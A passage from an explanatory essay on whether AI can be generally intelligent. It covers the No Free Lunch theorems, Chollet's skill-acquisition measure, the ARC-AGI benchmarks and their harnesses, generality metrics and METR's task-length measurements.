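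If the two cases in which all the berries are alike have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each, the rule is right with probability 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4, or 2/3. Its prediction when A and B disagree doesn't affect this probability. The opposite rule, which predicts that C will differ whenever A and B agree, is right only 1/3 of the time.

The theorem also depends on how we count mistakes. Wolpert (1995) points out that some learners are better than others if the penalty is the square of the error. In the berry example, even in a world without patterns, a cautious learner that always answered 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.25 every time, while one that answered 0 or 1 would average 0.5 under equal weights.

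### From the theorems to general intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could improve itself until it left human intelligence far behind. The relevant part of his argument is short:

1. A general intelligence would have to do better than chance across all possible problems.
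2. No problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems.
3. So there is no such thing as general intelligence.

Premise 2 is true only if "across all possible problems" means an average in which every problem counts equally. The conclusion follows only if premise 1 uses the phrase in the same sense, which would make it an absurd requirement. Nearly all the problems in that average have no pattern, so experience is useless. Under that average, even after a thousand heads in a row, the next toss of a coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. People who call human intelligence general mean something more like doing well on a wide range of the problems we actually meet, not success in a world without patterns, and the theorem does not rule that out.

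The equally weighted average also gives a person, an octopus and a coin the same score. Chollet went on to say that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, but the theorem cannot support this either. If all the ways the world might respond count equally, a person is no better than a coin at that problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main point was that we do not live in a random universe. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the next toss of a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 3/4 after two heads and no tails.

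The unequal weights in the berry example are the ones behind Laplace's rule. If a single coin decided all three labels, and every bias were equally likely, the probability would be 1/4 for three heads, 1/4 for three tails and 1/12 for each other combination. The rule assumes only that the coin's bias stays the same each time, not that it favours heads or tails.

Yudkowsky compares Laplace's rule with one that always gives heads a probability of 73%. The fixed rule is perfect for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it can also adjust to a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time. A person is more general still, because they would notice the pattern in HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a probability of about 1/3 for heads. Solomonoff's method, which considers every computable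 pattern, would be more general than a person, though no computer can run it. If the tosses turned out to be random, none of these flexible predictors would need to lose much accuracy.

This is a good answer to Chollet because it lets us say that one learner is more general than another without claiming that any learner is good at everything. Yudkowsky also notes that people can function on the Moon, where no human ancestor ever lived, because it has enough in common with the Earth for learning from experience to work there too.

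### What the theorems do establish

Wolpert uses the No Free Lunch theorems to show that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it faces. He never claimed that all methods work equally well in practice, and in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) he wrote that nobody should take the theorems as advocating equal weights for all problems. He also thinks it isn't enough to reply that the world has some structure, because we need to know which structure.

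The berries illustrate his point. If we moved the weights of 1/4 to the cases 001 and 110, the world would be just as orderly, but the rule of repeating the label would be right only 1/3 of the time. The original weights help a learner predict C, but they don't help with every task. Someone who only wanted to find a poisonous berry as quickly as possible would gain nothing by checking the berries in a particular order, because swapping the berries leaves the weights unchanged.

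Wolpert goes further and averages over all possible ways of assigning the weights. Every method ties again, by symmetry. On this average, cross-validation, which holds back some data and chooses the method that predicts it best, therefore does only as well on new data as "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that predicts it worst. Wolpert grants that it is hard to imagine a scientist preferring anti-cross-validation.

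Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald reply in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) that this only moves the problem up a level, since Wolpert now needs a reason to treat every set of weights equally. They argue that equal weights amount to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is hardly surprising that no learner then does better than another. They therefore think the burden of proof lies with Wolpert, who had put it on anyone who uses a particular learning algorithm.

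Their dispute is about whether we can justify a learning method before we have any evidence about the world, which is close to David Hume's question of why we should expect the future to resemble the past. The existence of general intelligence doesn't depend on the answer, because a system whose assumptions suit our world will learn many things in it even if nobody can prove those assumptions in advance.

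Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker theorem that needs no weights. For every learner that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. For instance, the rule of repeating the label fails when the berries are 0, 0 and 1, and the opposite rule succeeds. So no learner of this kind can be universal, and each must have some inductive bias, a tendency to expect certain patterns rather than others.

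Some learners can still be more general than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by Gordon Belot about computable methods for predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s. For each method, Belot found another that succeeds wherever the first does and in some other cases, so there are better and better methods but no best one. This supports Yudkowsky's ordering of learners, at least for some pairs, without requiring a decision about how much each problem counts.

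### Whether one bias can suit many problems

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that data from very different subjects all tend to be simple. This counts against the idea that, even in an orderly world, each subject could have its own kind of order and need its own specialist. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do. Random data are almost never simple in this sense, since the chance that a program can shorten a random string of bits by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million.

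Goldblum and colleagues used this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels in a large data set are random, almost certainly no model much simpler than the data can predict them noticeably better than guessing. They then showed that real data sets differ from random ones by using neural networks to compress the labels of pictures and of many tables of data to well below the length that random labels would need.

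In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took a type of network designed for recognising images and gave it tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on web pages, converted into images in which each pixel represented one column. The data had no spatial structure for the network to exploit, but the network still learned well enough for them to prove that much of its success would carry over to new cases. They also found that the language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to number sequences that simple formulas could generate, and that this tendency was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained language models with random settings showed some bias towards simple sequences.

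A preference for simplicity is still a bias, so none of this contradicts Wolpert. He made the same point about *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which showed that some learners are better than others if simple targets are more likely. Goldblum and colleagues add evidence that one bias can be useful across many subjects. This evidence is limited because people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern. The experiments also used a separately trained network for each table, so they show that one kind of learner can suit many subjects, but not that one trained system can master them all.

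### Hassabis and LeCun on human generality

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued against general intelligence by starting from the limits of human intelligence rather than from the theorems. He said on a podcast that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they cannot remember enough of the possible lines of play. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly* covers the dispute that followed in December 2025.

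Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, and that a system able to run any program could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also argued that although people play chess badly, it is more impressive that they invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

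The distinction between general and universal is right, and the weaker no-free-lunch theorem supports it, since a learner can succeed at a very wide range of problems without succeeding at all of them. The appeal to Turing machines is less convincing. With enough memory, a cheap laptop could also run any program, but someone would still need to find the right one. A system might in theory try every program, but that could take longer than the age of the universe, so this theoretical ability is weak evidence of how general a person is in an ordinary lifetime. Hassabis's example of inventing chess is better evidence, because it shows what people have done with the limited time and memory they have.

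The two men disagreed less about the technology. According to Fortune (2026), both said at Davos in January that the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence.

### The case for specialisation

In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues set out the argument in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They begin with the claim that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive. Walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier to program. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but ordinary computer programs play far better, so they conclude that he is good only by human standards. They argue that we overlook such limits because we judge ourselves on tasks that people can do.

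Those who argue that no intelligence can be general are right that it is circular to define generality by what people can do and then use people as the model of it. But their chess example compares skill at a single game, which doesn't measure breadth. Carlsen can lose to a program that only plays chess and still have a much wider range of abilities than it does. Their other example, echolocation in some animals, is better because most people lack that ability altogether.

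Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people have finite memory, time and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. This is true, but it again counts all problems equally. There are about 10^90 ways to label just 300 things as 0 or 1, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and almost all of them are patternless. No physical system could represent more than a tiny fraction of them, and no one has reason to mind that limit.

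Their more important argument is that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which made great advances in predicting the shapes of proteins because its makers designed it for that purpose. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another. In their view, an AI that predicts protein shapes and also folds laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either.

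This is a serious reason to expect specialists to outperform generalists at particular tasks, but it assumes that each task needs its own share of the energy. Often one skill covers many tasks. Anyone who has learned to add can add any of the 10^16 pairs of numbers with up to eight digits, without practising each pair. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help if the tasks share a structure, and Goldblum and colleagues give some evidence that many do. How much a generalist loses to specialists therefore has to be measured, and it may differ between groups of tasks.

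Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system might match specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Some large models already work roughly like this. But a system that used different parts to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry, and did both equally well, would still be general in the sense most people care about, just as a hospital can treat more diseases than any one of its doctors can.

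### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues then test existing definitions of AGI against three requirements: the goal must be achievable, the definition must be consistent, and there must be a way to measure progress. They reject all seven definitions they list. They judge four to be inconsistent, because those definitions use the word "general" but cover only human abilities or valuable work. They judge two others to be unachievable and one to lack a workable measure.

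The list is less damaging than it looks. Goldfeder and colleagues include OpenAI's definition twice, once under the wrong authors, and fault it first for inconsistency and then for lacking a measure, though they say that a definition can have more than one fault and that they name only one for each entry. The charge of inconsistency relies on reading "general" as "without any limit", the universal sense that Hassabis rejected. They call Legg and Hutter's definition unachievable because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. But that definition gives every agent a score, and an agent doesn't need the top score to count as more intelligent than another.

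Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans "at any task humans can do" and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and build an internal model of how the world works, but their definition does not require a particular design.

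The emphasis on adapting answers part of their own objection about resources. A young person might be able to become either a surgeon or a concert pianist but not have time to become both, and an SAI likewise would not need to have every skill at once. But its range covers everything people can do and more, which is at least as broad as most of the definitions they reject, so they still have the same ambition and have mostly just stopped using the word "general" for it.

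They also leave "utility" undefined, and say that the choice between economic value and some other standard makes little difference to their argument. But that choice would greatly affect the measurement. If one system learns languages quickly and another learns surgery quickly, someone has to decide how much each skill counts before calling either more adaptable. A fair comparison would also need to account for what each system knew at the start, since a system that already spoke Spanish would pick up Portuguese quickly even if it were a poor learner.

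## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed defining a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill it gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses.

### Why skill is not enough

Like Wang, Chollet argues that a high score is better evidence of an ability to learn when a person achieves it than when a machine does. A person who plays chess well must have learned to do so, but engineers wrote Deep Blue's methods of play into the program, so the intelligence in the program is the engineers' own.

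Developers can also give a program skill by using more data. Chollet describes a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. With enough examples it could master any video game, but those examples would not help it play a different one. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. But it could only handle a version with 16 of the game's 100 or more characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

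Chollet concludes that skill at a task never by itself demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to learn many new tasks. His argument is convincing about what we can infer from a score, but it doesn't show that intelligence is nothing more than learning efficiently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet himself wanted a definition that would help researchers build more flexible systems, and he does not claim that his is the one true definition.

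### The formula

Chollet distinguishes a learner from the skill it ends up with. The learner practises a task and produces a "skill program", which is a frozen copy of everything it can then do on that task. The test uses only this frozen copy, in new situations. With slightly simplified symbols, the learner's intelligence is:

I = average over tasks of [ω θ Σ_C p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The average covers a stated scope of tasks. For each task, ω is how much we value it and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. C is one possible course of practice and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses that bring the learner up to θ, so a learner that often fails scores lower.

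The remaining terms are the generalisation difficulty GD, the priors P and the experience E. All three depend on S, the shortest program that solves the task. H(S) is the length of S in bits, and H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given x. H is Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter also use.

P = [H(S) − H(S | learner at the start)] / H(S)

E = Σ_t [H(S | learner at step t) − H(S | learner at step t, data at step t)] / H(S)

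GD = H(S | learner at the start, simplest perfect practice program) / H(S)

P is the share of the solution that the learner has before any practice. E is the total useful information that practice offers and the learner does not yet have. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again the next time practice offers it, so E can be greater than 1. GD is the share of the solution found in neither the learner's starting knowledge nor the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice. If that program is also good enough for the test, GD is zero, because the test requires nothing new.

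Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game, and both always end up winning 90% of their games. S is 1,000 bits long, and each program starts with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. GD is 0.5 for both. The first program plays 20 games, which give it 800 bits of useful information, so E is 0.8. The second plays 2,000 games because it keeps missing what they reveal, and its total comes to 3,800 bits, or an E of 3.8. If ω is 1, their scores are:

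- First program: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.45
- Second program: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.11

They play equally well, but the first is four times as intelligent on this task. Suppose a designer builds 900 of the 1,000 bits into a third program, which needs only 100 bits from practice. P + E is 1, as for the first program, but GD is at most 0.1 because only a tenth of the solution was missing at the start. The third program's score is therefore at most 0.09, the lowest of the three, even though it needs the least practice.

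### The ARC-AGI tests

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Chollet also designed a test that tries to control priors and experience instead of measuring them. The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from very early in life. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things act with goals, and that small collections can be counted, as well as basic geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the test-taker must work out from a few examples. Here is a very easy puzzle of the same kind, with letters for colours:

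```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
R . .    . . .     . G .    . . .     Y . R    ? ? ?
. . B -> . . .     . G . -> . G .     . . R -> ? ? ?
. . .    R . B     . . .    . G .     . B .    ? ? ?
```

From the first example alone, the rule might be that every coloured square moves to the bottom row. The second example shows that the squares fall and pile up. The answer therefore has an empty top row, a single R at the right of the middle row, and Y, B and R along the bottom.

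ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles need several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the organisation to run the tests.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a square, but nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation has made 25 games public for demonstration and keeps 110 harder ones private, half for testing companies' models and half for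 a competition.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and an AI takes *a* actions, its score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with a small bonus for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. The score comes closer to measuring E (experience) than any other quantity in Chollet's formula, but it covers only experience during the test and doesn't count thinking between moves.

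The human baselines for the three versions are not equivalent. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline for the number of actions is the median among players who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck.

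### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written rules. Language models did badly for years, even as they grew much larger. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the leaderboard's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. By November 2026, the leading models had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and up to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's results table.

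When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the private games, 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that keeps the model's reasoning between requests. With the second harness and the maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

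The test's designers found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised them, because they had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

Astra was still much more expensive than human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, whereas the testers received about $13 per game they tried and $5 for each one they completed. Chollet's formula leaves out the cost of computation, though he suggests that others could add it.

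### Whose intelligence the score measures

With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it wrote on earlier turns and loses the rest of its reasoning. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve their reasoning and condense long conversations so that they fit in the context window. With reasoning effort switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness.

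The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's contribution. The adapter gives a model a better memory but does not tell it how to play. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's official scores were 7.8% on the private games and 13.3% on the public ones. Tripling either score would still leave it far below Astra's 99.9%, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the models.

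Human testers can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, but with the standard harness, a model keeps only what it wrote down after each move. The adapter therefore allows a fairer comparison with people, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, although it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games without the adapter.

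Newer models also do better with an adapter, but the gap varies. The table combines ARC Prize's results with figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

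Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. The foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves, to show how little a score on those games can mean. A harness that researchers built after studying three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. They also reran the low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result, which a person seeing a game for the first time could not do. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the same public games inside NVIDIA's own agent system. In both cases, researchers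 supplied part of the method for investigating the games. Astra came up with more of its own method, including a shorthand for recording a game's rules, its current state and Astra's plans.

### Objections to the measure

One objection is that nobody can measure a system's priors. Limiting the puzzles to core knowledge was meant to solve this problem, but it works only if the system has not learned about the test. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention ARC or explain the code. The foundation believes that developers had trained leading models on large amounts of similar material, deliberately or not. It therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 very different from the public ones, but outsiders still cannot check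 what a company has trained its model on.

Without a figure for priors, a higher ARC score does not always mean more intelligence in Chollet's sense. CompressARC, a small system that learns each puzzle from scratch with no other data, solves 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. Astra solves nearly all of it, but after training on a huge amount of text. CompressARC might be the more efficient learner, but nobody can calculate whether it is.

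Another objection is that evolution gave people a vast head start, so it is unfair to compare their few minutes of practice with a machine's years of training data. Chollet replies that evolution passes on information very slowly, and only about things that stay the same for many generations and affect survival. People also share much of their core knowledge with other primates. He therefore thinks human priors are modest enough for designers to list and build into machines.

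This reply deals with innate knowledge, but evolution may also have produced a very good method of learning. Chollet's measure rightly counts such a method as intelligence, wherever it came from. It is harder to decide when to start counting experience. A language model's training text is experience if we start before training, but what the model learned from it is a prior if we start afterwards. ARC-AGI-3 starts counting at the beginning of the test, for both people and machines. It measures how efficiently an educated adult or a trained model learns a new game, but not what it took to make either of them such a good learner.

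The formula would also give a score of zero to a system that could do every human job when it was first switched on, because GD would be zero for every job. Chollet accepts this because he regards skill as the product of intelligence, not intelligence itself. The problem is smaller in practice, since new jobs and situations keep appearing and such a system would have to learn or fall behind. But people who want to know whether AI can replace workers care about what it can do, regardless of how it acquired its skills, and Chollet's measure does not measure that.

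### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score would not prove a system has this ability, and it repeated the point when GPT-6 Astra got one. The benchmark's games show that a system can learn some unfamiliar things efficiently, but each game has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In running a shop, by contrast, customers change their minds and the owner has to decide what would count as success. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

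ARC Prize makes a harder test whenever models master the old one. It could be accused of moving the goalposts, but it has been open about this policy, and its definition of AGI covers far more than any one test could. Under the policy, a low score can count against a claim of AGI, but a high score can never establish it. Better evidence would be models doing as well as people at the first attempt on a series of new and varied tests. Models fell far short of this on ARC-AGI-3, where they scored almost nothing at first. The next opportunity will be ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

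### Bennett's artificial scientist

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett has something closer to invention in mind. In a 2025 overview of the field, he treats intelligence as adaptation, as Wang does, and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. He argues that the main obstacles are now the amounts of data and energy that AI systems need. Chollet's formula penalises a system for needing a lot of data but does not account for energy.

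The two definitions also differ in who sets the problem. In Chollet's framework, every task comes with a scoring function, and someone else has chosen the scope. Scientists have to decide which questions are worth asking, and often nobody can tell them whether an answer is right. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this work, because a player has to form hypotheses and choose actions to test them, but the game's designer already knows the answer.

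Recent results in mathematics come closer to real science. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, as evidence that AI can work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Bernhard Riemann posed that problem in 1859, and an artificial scientist would also need to come up with questions like his.

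## What makes an intelligence general

Researchers have proposed several marks of a general intelligence, and a system can have one without the others. Five common ones are breadth of tasks, transfer to new tasks, continued learning after training, autonomy over long tasks, and open-endedness. All five are separate from level of ability. An assistant that could do thousands of different tasks, all of them simple, would be general without being very able, unlike a calculator, which is very good at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

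### Five marks of generality

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, states it as a condition on a task τ drawn at random from a task distribution:

P(score on τ ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the passing score and δ is the share of tasks, by weight, that the system may fail. If θ is 70% and δ is 5%, the system must score at least 70% on tasks that make up at least 95% of the total weight, while staying within stated limits on time, memory and computing power. A smartphone with a thousand apps has a good deal of breadth, since it can play chess, plan a route and translate a menu. But it has no transfer, because nothing in the chess app helps the translation app.

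A system shows transfer if practice on some tasks makes it better at different ones. Majumdar's condition compares two copies of a system on new tasks, after only one has practised on other tasks from the same distribution. The practised copy must do better on average by some fixed margin. A neural network that has learned to recognise everyday objects in photographs usually needs fewer examples to learn to tell bird species apart, so it shows transfer, but it can only classify pictures. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. According to Musser, their reason was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

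Continued learning means that a system keeps improving from experience after its developers finish training it. A spam filter that adjusts whenever its user marks a message as junk has this ability but none of the others. Language models mostly lack it, because conversations don't change the numbers inside them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls the result "amnesia", since a model has to learn the context again in every interaction.

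Developers can partly make up for this by letting a model keep notes or giving it a very long input. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and warns against mistaking them for real breadth. The warning seems more justified for skills than for facts, since someone with a poor memory can rely on a diary but can't learn the violin by rereading notes about it.

Autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without a person's help. An airliner's autopilot can follow a programmed route for ten hours but can do nothing else.

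Open-endedness is the least familiar of the five. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if its output is novel and learnable, meaning that it keeps surprising an observer who can still learn from it. A clock fails because its output soon stops being surprising, and a random number generator fails because its past numbers don't help predict the next one. AlphaGo came close during its training, when it played against itself and found moves that surprised expert players, who then learned from them. But it played only Go, which has a finite number of positions, so the surprises would eventually have run out.

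Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, but their definition of open-endedness depends on the observer. If a machine's discoveries became too difficult for any human to follow, it would no longer be open-ended for us, but it might still be for a more intelligent observer.

### Breadth depends on which tasks count

Majumdar proves that whether an agent counts as an AGI can depend entirely on the task distribution. The proof uses one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly, with the passing score set between the two results. The agent passes if the first task has all the weight and fails if the second has all the weight. The agent is the same in both cases, so the statement "this system is an AGI" is incomplete until someone says which tasks count and how much.

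Nobody would use a distribution with only one task, so it matters more whether small changes to the distribution could reverse the verdict. Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small ones can, but the proof only covers changes larger than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose we tolerate failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 2%. Moving 1% of the weight from the existing tasks to one that the system always fails raises its failure rate to just under 3%, so it still passes. We would have to move about 3.1% of the weight to make it fail. A tiny change could therefore disqualify only a system that barely passed.

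The same reasoning applies to people, whom many definitions treat as the standard case of generality. Majumdar objects that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for "human-level" to be a single standard. Their competence also depends on the task, since they fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine. Majumdar therefore calls human-level intelligence "a sociological comparison", not a definition, and adds that humans do not satisfy any formal notion of generality. That claim is too strong, because people could satisfy Majumdar's own definition if the distribution of tasks suited them.

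A suitable distribution might consist of the tasks in ordinary human lives, weighted by how often they come up. People do well at these tasks partly because people created many of them. A job that nobody could do would not exist, and people design offices and schools to suit human memory and attention. Testing a machine on this distribution is a reasonable way to find out whether it could take over human work. But a good human score would not show that people are general in an absolute sense.

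A definition that requires a machine to do every task that some human can do sets a standard that no individual human meets. Few airline pilots, for example, could also draft a will or repair a violin.

### Measuring generality separately from ability

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues propose a way to measure the generality of a single agent, which the g factor cannot do. They consider an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. Their metric therefore measures how sharply success falls as difficulty rises.

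Let h be a task's difficulty and ψ(h) the share of tasks at that difficulty that the agent solves. The agent's capability Ψ is the area under the curve of ψ(h). A second quantity, M, also adds up the agent's successes but multiplies each by its difficulty:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Spread = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality = 1 / spread

Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10. One agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Another solves half of the tasks at every difficulty, perhaps because it can do all the algebra and none of the history. Both have an average score of 50% and a capability of 5.

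- First agent: M = 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and generality is infinite.
- Second agent: M = 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and generality is 0.2.

The first agent is also more predictable. If it solves one task, we know it can solve every easier one, but we can't use difficulty ratings to predict which tasks the second agent will solve.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, animals and machines. They gave 496 people 23 mazes and found almost no correlation (0.03) between capability and generality, after adjusting generality for the range of difficulties. About 13% of the people did relatively better on the harder mazes than on the easier ones. In a test with letter sequences, two simple programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people who took it. The programs could solve some difficult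 sequences of the kind they were built for but failed at simple ones with other patterns.

The results depend on the tasks and on the measure of difficulty. In a benchmark of simple environments, Q-learning again matched people in capability but scored higher on generality. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, changing the measure of difficulty changed which program was the most general. Before the metric can make "general" precise, someone has to choose the tasks and rate their difficulty, which is often the hardest part.

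### How long a task AI agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measurements of autonomy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to show how an AI's success rate falls as the human time rises. An AI with a five-hour horizon may take much less than five hours to finish such tasks, because the horizon measures human time.

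*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that were hard enough.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, because two doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours give 48 hours after a little over seven months, and Astra came out about that long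 after Opus 4.6.

The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 40 hours might really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92 hours.

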